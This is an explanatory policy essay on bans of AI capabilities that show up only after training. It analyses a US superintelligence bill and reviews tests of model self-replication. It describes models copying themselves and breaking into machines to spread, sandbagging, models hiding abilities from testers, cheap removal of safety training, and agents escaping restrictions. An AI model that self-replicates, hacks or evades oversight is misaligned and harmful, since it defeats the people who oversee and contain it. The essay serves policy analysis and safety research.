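# Bans on AI capabilities that can be detected only after training

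## Why a ban on a capability can come too late

Several bills, draft treaties and public appeals would prohibit AI systems with certain capabilities. Three capabilities come up repeatedly: recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems in repeated rounds with little or no human direction; autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to new computers and keeps itself running without human approval; and superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. Supporters want such systems never to exist, or at least not until somebody can show that they are safe. But a developer mostly learns what a model can do by building it and then testing it, so it can break the ban weeks before the developer or any regulator has the evidence to know.

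The broadest demand of this kind is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley launched during the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. A red line is a threshold or behaviour that a rule prohibits outright. More than 300 prominent people have now signed the call, which urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026 and to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". The campaign endorses no particular list, but one of its examples is a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Chinese and Western scientists had already backed that idea in Beijing in 2024.

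A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, released its Statement on Superintelligence. The one-sentence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement had almost 65,000 signatures by the end of October. One signatory, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. On his reading, developers would have to show that a system is safe before building it.

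Governments are some way behind. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*). That year ends about eleven months after the red lines campaign's deadline. Mandatory testing may be useful, but it can begin only once there is a model to test.

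### How a developer makes a model

The developer first decides how big the model will be, what data it will learn from and how many chips the work will take, and then commits the money. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Staff then collect, clean and filter the data.

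Pretraining comes next and usually takes the most computing power. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model processes billions or trillions of examples, typically predicting the next word of a text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. Nobody writes these numbers by hand. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

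Post-training then shapes the model's skills and conduct. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They tend to alternate this training with quick tests until the model does what they want. Pretraining and post-training together make up a training run. During the run, developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which they can test much as they would a finished model.

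Formal capability evaluations follow the training run and test what the model can do when someone tries hard to draw out its abilities. Staff then start using the model for their own work (internal use), and finally the company releases it through an app or a paid interface, or as weights that anyone can download. In practice, companies do not always follow this order. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal use, recommends that companies test models for scheming (covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend) before using them internally, so some companies probably do not already do this.

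### Why nobody can look the ability up

Suppose that on the last day of training, an inspector has full access to a company's files, including the training code, the training plan and the weights, and wants to know whether the new model can copy itself to a rented server.

A model's training code describes a learning procedure whose objective may be only to predict the next word, and abilities arise as by-products of getting better at that. An expert might estimate the model's general level from the chips, data and training time listed in the training plan, but the plan doesn't list the skills the model will have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge in a new model, and researchers still dispute how unpredictable the abilities that appear suddenly in larger models are.

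The weights are a better place to look, since they contain whatever the model has learned. But there are billions or trillions of them, and information about any one skill tends to be spread across the network. Researchers in interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, have to make large simplifying assumptions to connect parts of a network with behaviour. Their methods may well improve, but knowing what each part responds to would still leave them far from knowing whether the whole model can finish a long task on an unfamiliar computer.

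Better interpretability would still not show everything a model can do, because its abilities also depend on how it is used. The same model can do more with a better prompt, more time to reason, or scaffolding, which is software that gives it memory, a browser and a command line. An inspector who understood the weights perfectly would still have to guess what prompts and software people might use with them.

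Testing can show that a model has a capability, for example when it copies itself to the server, but it is harder to show that a model lacks one. If the model does not copy itself, the testers may have failed to draw out a capability it has, which evaluators call the elicitation gap. In experiments, models have also deliberately underperformed on purpose-built tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

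### Four things a ban can target

Whether a ban comes too late depends heavily on how legislators word it. A ban can target an input to AI development, an activity, a property of the finished system, or a use of that system.

| Target | Example of a rule | When an inspector could spot a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Input | No training run above a set amount of computing power | Before the run, from the plan and the chips |
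| Activity | No letting AI systems run AI research without human direction | When the activity starts |
| Property | No system that is able to improve or copy itself | After training, by testing |
| Use | No mass surveillance with AI | When somebody does it |

A limit on inputs works early because chips are easy to count and the developer knows in advance how many it will use. But inputs are an inaccurate measure of risk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on restricting large pretraining runs, yet even it calls pretraining compute a "highly imperfect proxy for risk". Risk can also come from other activities, such as post-training or running a model. Bans on activities and uses have a different advantage, because people can break them only by doing something they could decide not to do. Enforcement may still come after the harm, as it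 does with most crimes.

A developer can break a ban on a property unintentionally. It starts a lawful training run, the ability appears partway through, and from then on the company has a prohibited model. Of the four targets, only this one has the full timing problem, because neither side can tell that the ability has appeared until the model is tested.

Discussions of red lines tend to blur the difference between banning a behaviour and banning a capability. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell and eight colleagues, divides red lines into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours. Governments would typically punish bad uses afterwards, while rules on behaviour might also need requirements beforehand, such as licensing, or certification based on a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe). This division is helpful,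 but "behaviour" covers two different rules. A ban on self-copying is broken when a system copies itself, whereas a ban on the ability to self-copy is broken as soon as training produces that ability, even if the model never uses it.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives four examples of red lines on AI behaviour. The line on cyberattacks concerns uncontrolled release, and the line on weapons of mass destruction concerns deployment. Only the other two cover development. One is on self-replication and self-improvement, and the other is on systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them. These two are the hard cases, because a developer could cross the line before detecting the capability.

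### A timeline

In a hypothetical but realistic schedule, a company spends 90 days on pretraining, 30 on post-training and 14 on testing, then releases the model on day 135. A law prohibits developing any system capable of autonomous replication. The model gains this ability on day 100, during post-training that teaches it to operate a computer. Formal testing begins on day 121 and detects the ability on day 134, when the company has been in breach for 34 days without anyone knowing.

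Whether those days matter depends on where harm can begin, and that differs between the three abilities.

Harm from self-improvement can begin with internal use, without any customers involved. If staff do not wait for the results, it could begin on day 121, when they first use the model to design its successor. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress "through inference alone", that is, simply by running. A law that applied only at release would not cover this harm, and the company might have little reason to release the model at all.

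With replication, harm begins when a copy gets out, by theft or escape. A thief can take a checkpoint from day 100 onwards, and does not need to know what it can do. The weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Escape requires a running model with tools and a network connection, which it may have during post-training, during internal use, or during the test itself. (A tester checking for replication gives the model a computer and encourages it to copy itself, so the containment had better be good.)

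Superintelligence is the most speculative case. A system that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks would presumably outperform the people testing it, so harm could conceivably begin during testing or even during training. Harm during training seems less likely in pretraining, when the model only predicts text and its outputs are not acted on, than in post-training, when it may be using real tools to carry out tasks, but nobody has evidence that would settle how much less likely.

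On day 134, a regulator can order the company not to release the model, or to delete it. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that advocates halting frontier AI development, argues that deletion would not solve the problem between rival states, because once others know that a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy, even if it has. This argument is strongest for treaties. A national regulator with access to one company's logs and staff has a better chance of confirming the deletion, though it could hardly be certain. Containing a model is also harder than preventing it, because training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips and running the model only a few.

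### The case against relying on tests before release

David Janků's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, gives five reasons why testing a model before release is not enough. First, dangerous abilities may appear only later, for instance when someone adds scaffolding or trains the model further. In one case, researchers removed a model's safety training for as little as $200. Second, advanced models might recognise a test and hide what they can do. Third, a company may decide not to release a dangerous model but lose it through theft or accident, as happened when Meta's LLaMA leaked. Fourth, competition pushes companies to cut corners. Fifth, agents that keep learning after release may drift away from the system that was tested.

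Of these reasons, only the risk of theft or accident is strictly about timing. If models hide abilities or acquire them after release, a test on day 60 fails for much the same reasons as a test on day 121, so testing earlier helps little. Janků's example of competitive pressure is a fatal crash in 2018, in which Uber's engineers had disabled a self-driving car's emergency brake. The example is more apt than the essay suggests, because the car was a test vehicle and the death happened before there was any product to release.

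The obvious objection is that most models harm nobody until someone uses them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, accepts much of this. Testing before release makes sense if most of the risk comes from malicious customers or mass adoption, as with cars and toys, and METR agrees that such testing prevents many harms. Acting early also has drawbacks. OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for most of 2019 for fear of misuse, and a ban on models of that class would look foolish now.

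METR argues that powerful AI differs from toys because merely possessing it can endanger outsiders. A company can end the risk from a model's public or internal use by stopping that use, but stopping a training run does not remove the risk that someone steals what it has already produced. This seems right, but it applies only to the fairly small class of abilities that can do serious damage through internal use, theft or escape. If the worst a model can do is write convincing scam emails, testing it before release is probably early enough.

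For that small class, Janků wants governments to require "pre-development safety guarantees". Probably no one could give one. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that also advocates red lines, considers whether developers of current language models can prove that their systems will not cross a given line, and concludes that "probably they cannot". The essay is about finished models awaiting deployment, which developers can at least examine. It still holds developers to this standard, by analogy with nuclear power, where an operator must prove a very low probability of failure before operation. But engineers can calculate that probability from a reactor's design. Applying the same standard to a model on day 0 would amount to a ban on training.

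There are three ways to make the decision earlier, though none is a guarantee. Developers can forecast a planned model's abilities before training starts and, as METR recommends, decline to build a model their safeguards could not handle. They can test checkpoints during training and stop when one comes too close to the banned capability. Or a government can require a licence for large training runs, with the forecast and the checkpoint tests as conditions.

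## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now before the US Congress, combines some of these earlier checks with a ban based on what a finished system can do. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September as H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

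The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and by early December there was no sign that either chamber had taken it up. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. The text still matters because Casar has pointed to it as a guide for a narrower bill next year.

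### The definition, clause by clause

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from 3 September, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The other is a system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

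The text they introduced three weeks later looks somewhat narrower. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that are able to destroy or disempower humanity. The summary's wording shows the timing problem better, because the point at which a developer could first know that a phrase applied is different for each phrase.

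A system "exhibits" an ability when somebody sees it, normally during a test. In the earlier hypothetical schedule, that happens on day 134, or a few weeks sooner if the company tests checkpoints. Read literally, the word also gives companies a reason not to test, because an untested model has not exhibited any ability. A court would probably avoid that reading, but "has" would be a safer verb.

The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" is presumably there to close the elicitation gap, and it moves the legal breach earlier. By the end of pretraining on day 90, the base model may already hold most of the knowledge it needs, and a month of routine post-training will supply the rest. If a month of routine work counts as easy, the company is in breach on day 90, ten days before the finished ability appears on day 100. But the company still finds out on day 134, because it has to make a modification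 to learn whether it works. It is therefore in breach without knowing it for 44 days instead of 34.

The same phrase also makes a model's legal status depend on what other people invent. Someone could publish new scaffolding six months after a model's release that makes a lawful model prohibited without changing its weights. The phrase also leaves unclear how easy a modification must be. Removing a model's safety training for $200 surely qualifies. A million-dollar round of further training might or might not, since it is cheap compared with the original run but costs far more than most people can afford.

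The phrase "match or exceed" is also unclear. A developer can know a model's score on a particular exam within hours, but whether the score amounts to human-level ability depends on which humans the law means (the average adult or the best specialist) and on how many tasks make a "broad range". On a broad reading, the ban would cover systems that already exist. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI at about human level.

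This is the basis of the objection that the sponsors would ban human-level AI under the name of superintelligence. The objection seems right about the summary. The bill as introduced answers much of it by using "beats" instead of "match" and "most" instead of "a broad range", though a model that outdoes the average person in most domains would still be much weaker than one that outdoes everybody. Public usage also blurs the distinction. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump told the UN he would use the word "superintelligence" for AI in general, because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

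It is even harder to say when a system meets the disempowerment clause, because nobody can test for it directly. Evaluators can measure component skills such as hacking, persuasion, weapons design and long-range planning, then infer what a system might do with all of them. Whether it could "execute" such a plan also depends on factors outside the weights, including how many copies are running, what accounts and money they control, and how good the defences are. The same model might be able to do it with a hundred thousand copies but not with one. A developer could form a judgement at almost any stage, even from the training plan, but the only conclusive evidence would be the event itself. "Undermining" the US government is a much lower standard, which a very good hacking system might meet, and it would at least be possible to test for that.

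### Precursor traits

The introduced bill also bans systems well short of superintelligence. It covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. The bill lists six, including a system's capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, hack into computers by getting around restrictions, "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them, and the ban on deployment extends to internal use.

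There is a sensible reason to ban a precursor to superintelligence. Suppose models can automate AI research two generations before they reach superintelligence. Testing would still detect the earlier ability late, but a 34-day delay would matter little if superintelligence were two years away.

In 2025, before there was a bill, the lawyer Katalina Hernández made the general argument that a law needs measurable precursors. Her model was the nuclear rules, which specify 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. People who campaign for a ban often instead describe the outcome they fear, such as systems that could cause human extinction.

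The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material, uses those figures as the amounts from which it cannot rule out a bomb. They are conventions, and not especially strict ones, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium. This supports Hernández's argument, because it shows that a threshold can be useful without being exactly right. More importantly, the material exists before the weapon does. Inspectors can weigh the plutonium a bomb would need before anyone builds one. The agency estimates that turning plutonium into weapon parts takes from about a week, for pure metal, to some months, for spent reactor fuel, so an inspector who finds some missing has a little time to act.

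Hernández's examples of precursors for AI are themselves capabilities, so they don't have this advantage. Her argument is good against bans that describe only a catastrophe, and it explains why a list of precursors is better than a bare prohibition on superintelligence. But the list only moves the timing problem to an earlier and, one hopes, less dangerous ability. Computing power, which inspectors can count in advance, is probably the closest thing AI has to plutonium. The comparison is still loose, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires, while the physics of plutonium doesn't change.

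The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 identified prohibited guns partly by model name and partly by listed characteristics, much as the bill does with precursor traits. A rifle maker could see from a drawing whether a gun had a listed feature, such as a bayonet mount, and leave it off. An AI developer cannot see from a model's design whether it will be able to deceive people, and would struggle to remove that ability, since a model that can write fiction or play poker can presumably write a convincing lie.

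The bans also can't act as a tripwire if companies have already crossed it. Reason points out that when the sponsors introduced the bill, they said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which are two of the six banned traits. In some support of the research claim, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" is debatable, but as the article says, that word does not qualify "automate". On the sponsors' own account, then, several companies would be in breach on the day the law took effect.

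Schlangen's other complaint is that the bill bans systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. This seems much weaker, because any preventive rule does the same, including the rule on plutonium.

### What acts before, during and after training

The ban is only one of the bill's tools, and the others apply at different times.

| Tool | When it acts | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
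| Pause on systems whose training takes 10^25 operations or more | Before training | Planned computing power |
| Charter for companies that build or sell advanced AI | Before training, once the pause ends | The company's line of business |
| Plan submitted to the department | Before training, once the pause ends | The intention to build |
| Monitoring for dangerous capabilities | During training and afterwards | A test result |
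| Federal approval | After training, before public deployment | A finished system |
| Supervised removal of a capability | After training | A capability somebody has found |
| Supervised destruction | After training | A finding of superintelligence |

Most of the Act's preventive effect would come from the pause, because its limit of 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion) applies to an input that an inspector can check before a training run starts. While the pause lasts, the ban on superintelligence would add little for large new runs. Runs just below the limit are a gap, and so are models trained before the law, at least if companies may keep improving them with small amounts of further training and better scaffolding.

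According to Stan, the pause would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, prevention would depend on the charter and the plan. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment. On that description, a company could file its plan, train the model and let its own researchers use it for months before anybody had to approve anything. The ban on internal use of systems with precursor traits is supposed to cover those months, but it works only if somebody already knows that the model has such a trait. The department might be able to refuse a plan outright under its charter conditions or rules. If not, the most useful amendment would be to require approval of the plan as well as the product.

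Monitoring "at all stages of the lifecycle" would shorten the delay. If the department tested a checkpoint every ten days and each test took two weeks, an ability that appeared on day 100 would be in that day's checkpoint and the result would arrive on day 114, so the breach would last 14 days instead of 34. An ability that appeared on day 101 would not be in a tested checkpoint until day 110, and the breach would last 23 days. More frequent and faster tests would shorten the breach further but could not eliminate it, because a test can detect an ability only once it exists. To prevent the breach, the department would have to stop runs some way below the line, and the summary does not mention any such margin.

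Monitors also miss things. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the press release accompanying the summary, Sanders's Senate office complains that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that a large group of its agents had broken out of their restrictions in July.

### Removing a capability, destroying a system

After training, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands or to conduct unauthorised cyberattacks. Developers usually do this with more training, which teaches the model to refuse or to forget. The removal tends to be shallow, which is why researchers could undo a model's safety training so cheaply. If the clause about easy modification applies, shallow removal would not make the model legal, since a system whose forbidden ability anyone can restore for a few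 hundred dollars "can easily be modified to exhibit" it. The clause would then require either much deeper removal than developers can now demonstrate, or deletion.

Destruction means deleting the weights. If the developer holds every copy, this ends internal use of the model and the risk of later theft, and anyone who wants the model back has to pay for another training run. The second attempt would be quicker, though, because the staff would still know that the training method works, and the code and data would survive unless the department destroyed them too.

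Deletion achieves much less once a copy has leaked, because the thief still has that copy. Destroying the original might even do harm, because it would leave the thief with the only working copy and defenders with nothing to study. A government in that position would probably want to keep one copy under heavy guard, which a mandatory destruction rule might not allow. Deletion is even less reliable for a system that truly fits the second definition, because a system that can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity can presumably also act to avoid being deleted.

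The sponsors' "corporate death penalty" would force a company to close. A failed company normally passes its assets to creditors, and the most valuable asset in this case would be the prohibited weights, so the department would want to make sure they were deleted first.

### Attempts, and builders who did not foresee the result

Sanders and Casar would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals. They compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But unlike someone building a nuclear weapon, an AI developer may not know until after training whether a model has a prohibited capability.

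In American criminal law, an attempt generally requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. This standard fits the pause well, because a company that wants a run of 10^26 operations and divides it on paper into eleven runs just under the limit knows it is evading the limit, and prosecutors could act before training started.

Whether a prosecutor could charge a builder with attempting to violate the ban depends on what the builder was aiming at. Several large companies have said publicly that they are working towards superintelligence. A prosecutor could plausibly use such a statement to charge an attempt from the first day of training, long before any test, and this is the only way a ban on a capability could operate early. Companies could easily respond by no longer making such statements. A company that sincerely says it wants a better coding assistant has no intent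 to build superintelligence, so it has not attempted to build it even if its training run produces it.

That company may still have committed the completed offence. According to Reason, the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A developer who scales up a model that almost crossed the line last time would risk conviction. A careful forecast that turned out wrong probably would not be reckless, which seems fair, since 20 years is a long sentence for a forecasting error. The department could still order deletion without convicting anyone.

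Recklessness depends on what people knew, so a company that commissions an honest forecast creates evidence against itself, which it could avoid by never asking and then claiming ignorance. The bill's required plan could fix this if it had to include a forecast. A similar problem arises after training. Possessing a banned system is also an offence, so a researcher who finds the ability on day 134 has discovered that the company is breaking the law. Unless the law protects people who report promptly, some will be tempted to test less thoroughly or keep the result to themselves.

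Investors pay before training, when they know less about the future model than anyone, so in practice the ban on funding could only affect those who kept paying after a test had detected a banned capability.

### Costs, and the sponsors' case

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects that a ban would sacrifice too much. The losses would differ by part of the bill. A ban on systems that outperform people in most domains would give up whatever those systems would have discovered, possibly including many medical advances, and nobody can credibly estimate that loss. The pause and the precursor list would cause more immediate losses, because they apply to the kind of model that companies already sell. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he told reporters he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs".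 The breadth of the list weakens this reply, because a model good enough to design drugs may well know enough chemistry to help with a chemical weapon, and so fall under the list.

Others worry about rivals abroad. The week the bill was introduced, Trump said at the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the US was ahead of China by a lot. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The sponsors want the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, backed by export controls, but their pause would begin without waiting for one. Some sympathetic groups also have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the two lawmakers "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

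The sponsors think the possible losses are far greater than those from delayed products. Sanders compared the danger to Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and some of the people building the technology agree. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Casar says AI is less regulated than the average food truck. The sponsors also argue that they are only holding companies to promises they have already made. Sanders's Senate office quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their systems outgrew their safeguards, along with a similar commitment that Anthropic made in 2023, and says that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up its promise.

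A legal duty would be harder to drop than a voluntary promise. But voluntary promises have the same weakness as the ban, because a company can halt only when it knows that its model has gone too far.

Casar may get another chance to fix the act's wording. In an interview released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority in the new Congress and might even win Republican support. Such a bill could prohibit letting AI systems run AI research without human direction, a breach that an inspector with access to a company's logs could spot soon after it started. But when asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing act, which uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it, and prohibits a system's capacity to automate research. If the new bill copies that language, companies will again have to finish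 training a model before they can find out whether they were allowed to train it.

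## Autonomous replication: a red line tested on finished models

Researchers have tested for replication longer than for most abilities that a ban might cover, so the history of those tests is a good guide to how late evidence of a banned ability arrives. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together Chinese and Western experts, met in Beijing and produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, among them the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The first of the statement's five red lines forbids any system that is "able to copy or improve itself" unless it has "explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

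The signatories saw the timing problem and wanted scientists to turn the red lines into workable tests before there was a "meaningful risk of them being crossed". They also wanted developers to be responsible for demonstrating that their systems would not cross those lines.

### What a test of that sentence would measure

The word "able" makes this a ban on a capability, so a tester can tell a model to copy itself and see whether it succeeds. The instruction is a kind of human approval, but the more important question is whether the model then needs assistance. Whether a model would copy itself unasked is a separate question. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when the service they were running came under strain. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*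 (2026) describes a newer test of this tendency, in which an automated process periodically cuts back the services that the agent is running.

"Itself" is also hard to define. A closed model's weights sit on its owner's servers, out of the model's reach, so testers usually ask it to set up some other model instead. "Assistance" can mean many things. A model has had some help if it copies its files onto a computer somebody has lent it, but none if it finds a computer, pays for it or breaks into it, and keeps the copy running while people try to remove it. Most of the disagreement about whether AI has crossed this line is over that difference.

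The clause about new systems covers even more, because a model could reproduce by training a successor. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested several ways of doing this, including having a model teach a "child" from its own output. Small language models can replicate and even evolve this way, and the leading models can write programs that do it. But it remains technically and economically infeasible for a large model to teach a successor, so the tests that follow all concern copying.

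### GPT-4, tested before release

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, try early versions. The testers let the model run code and checked whether it could make money, set up copies of itself and keep them running. They found it ineffective at this, though it could do parts of the task. With researchers' help, it got a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots) by claiming to have poor eyesight.

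This test had the best timing of any in this history because OpenAI could still have held the model back. But OpenAI had finished training the base model in August 2022, so a ban on developing the ability would have come too late. The testers could not train the model further to draw out its abilities, and they never had access to the version OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could work with longer texts.

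### Copying to a supplied machine

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested whether models could literally copy themselves. The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave 32 open-weight models, which anyone can download, the same general-purpose scaffolding. They told each model to replicate itself on a second machine, and supplied the machine and the login details. The model had to work out how to move its own files, identify missing software, and start a separate copy that would answer a message. Each model had ten attempts, with a limit of 40 minutes or two hours depending on its size.

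Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The best two, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters (weights) and a Qwen model from Alibaba with 33 billion, succeeded in 70% of attempts. A Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 30%. Each model had only ten attempts, and a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing all ten, so some of the other 21 may well have the ability too.

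Pan and colleagues presented this as contradicting OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose tests had found that stronger models could complete only a few of the sub-tasks in replication. They suspect that the companies did not try hard enough to draw the ability out. That may be part of the reason, but the tasks also differed. OpenAI's included a bitcoin wallet and DeepMind's a commercial cloud service, while the Fudan team had given its models the access they needed.

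The dates are more troubling than the percentages. Based on the models' release dates, the team concluded that some models may have been able to replicate autonomously since June 2024, three months after the Beijing meeting and about nine months before the team's study appeared.

### Getting computers and money, and staying there

RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers much of what the Fudan team left out. It separately tests whether an AI can obtain a model's weights, obtain computers, install a copy on them, and keep it there. One task is to pass a financial service's identity checks, and another is to buy computing time. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded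 more than 60% of the time.

The leading models were best at simplified versions of the early stages, getting computers and money, but struggled to install a copy and keep access to it. The Institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

Air and colleagues cite another RepliBench result, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model already on sale at the time, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The scoring allows ten attempts and counts a success if any works, so a model that succeeds on about 7% of single attempts would score 50%. This standard is fair for a program that can keep trying unnoticed, but generous if a failed attempt would alert somebody.

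### Breaking in as well

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research combined the steps in one test, telling models to break into a second machine and install a complete working copy of a model there. Open-weight models copied themselves, while closed models, which cannot reach their own weights, installed a Qwen model. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 each succeeded in 33% of runs, and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%. One larger Qwen model refused 62% of the time, though rewording the request could get round this.

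In a separate run, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human help, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next machine. Each target had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers had set up the address of the next one in advance. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world is probably finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips, which they did not test. In *Import AI 467*, Clark described another prototype from 2026, by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, that uses open-weight models to compromise computers and then runs on the chips it finds there.

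In October, Anthropic's researchers tested whether a model could run on much smaller computers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that they split one of Google's open models across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran, though slowly. They also released an AI worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, in a simulated network of eight devices. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step, and it reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but not the whole sequence.

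According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the researchers acknowledged that the devices required no login and that the model directing the worm ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, said the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and even so failed to support the headline. He has a point about the headline, since a worm that depends on an outside server has not fully replicated. But the researchers called their result an upper bound, and the finding that small models can already do most of the steps doesn't depend on the devices lacking a login.

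| Test | Status of the models | What the testers supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, before March 2023 | Unreleased | Scaffolding and researchers' help | Ineffective |
| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | Already downloadable | A machine and its login | 11 of 32 models succeeded |
| RepliBench, 2025 | Released, mostly closed | Each skill as a separate task | Best models above 60% on 11 tests |
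| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Downloadable or on sale | An undefended machine with a known flaw | Up to 33% for open models, 81% for closed |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Already downloadable | Devices without a login, and a server | One model succeeded, in 4 of 5 trials |

### Has anything crossed the line?

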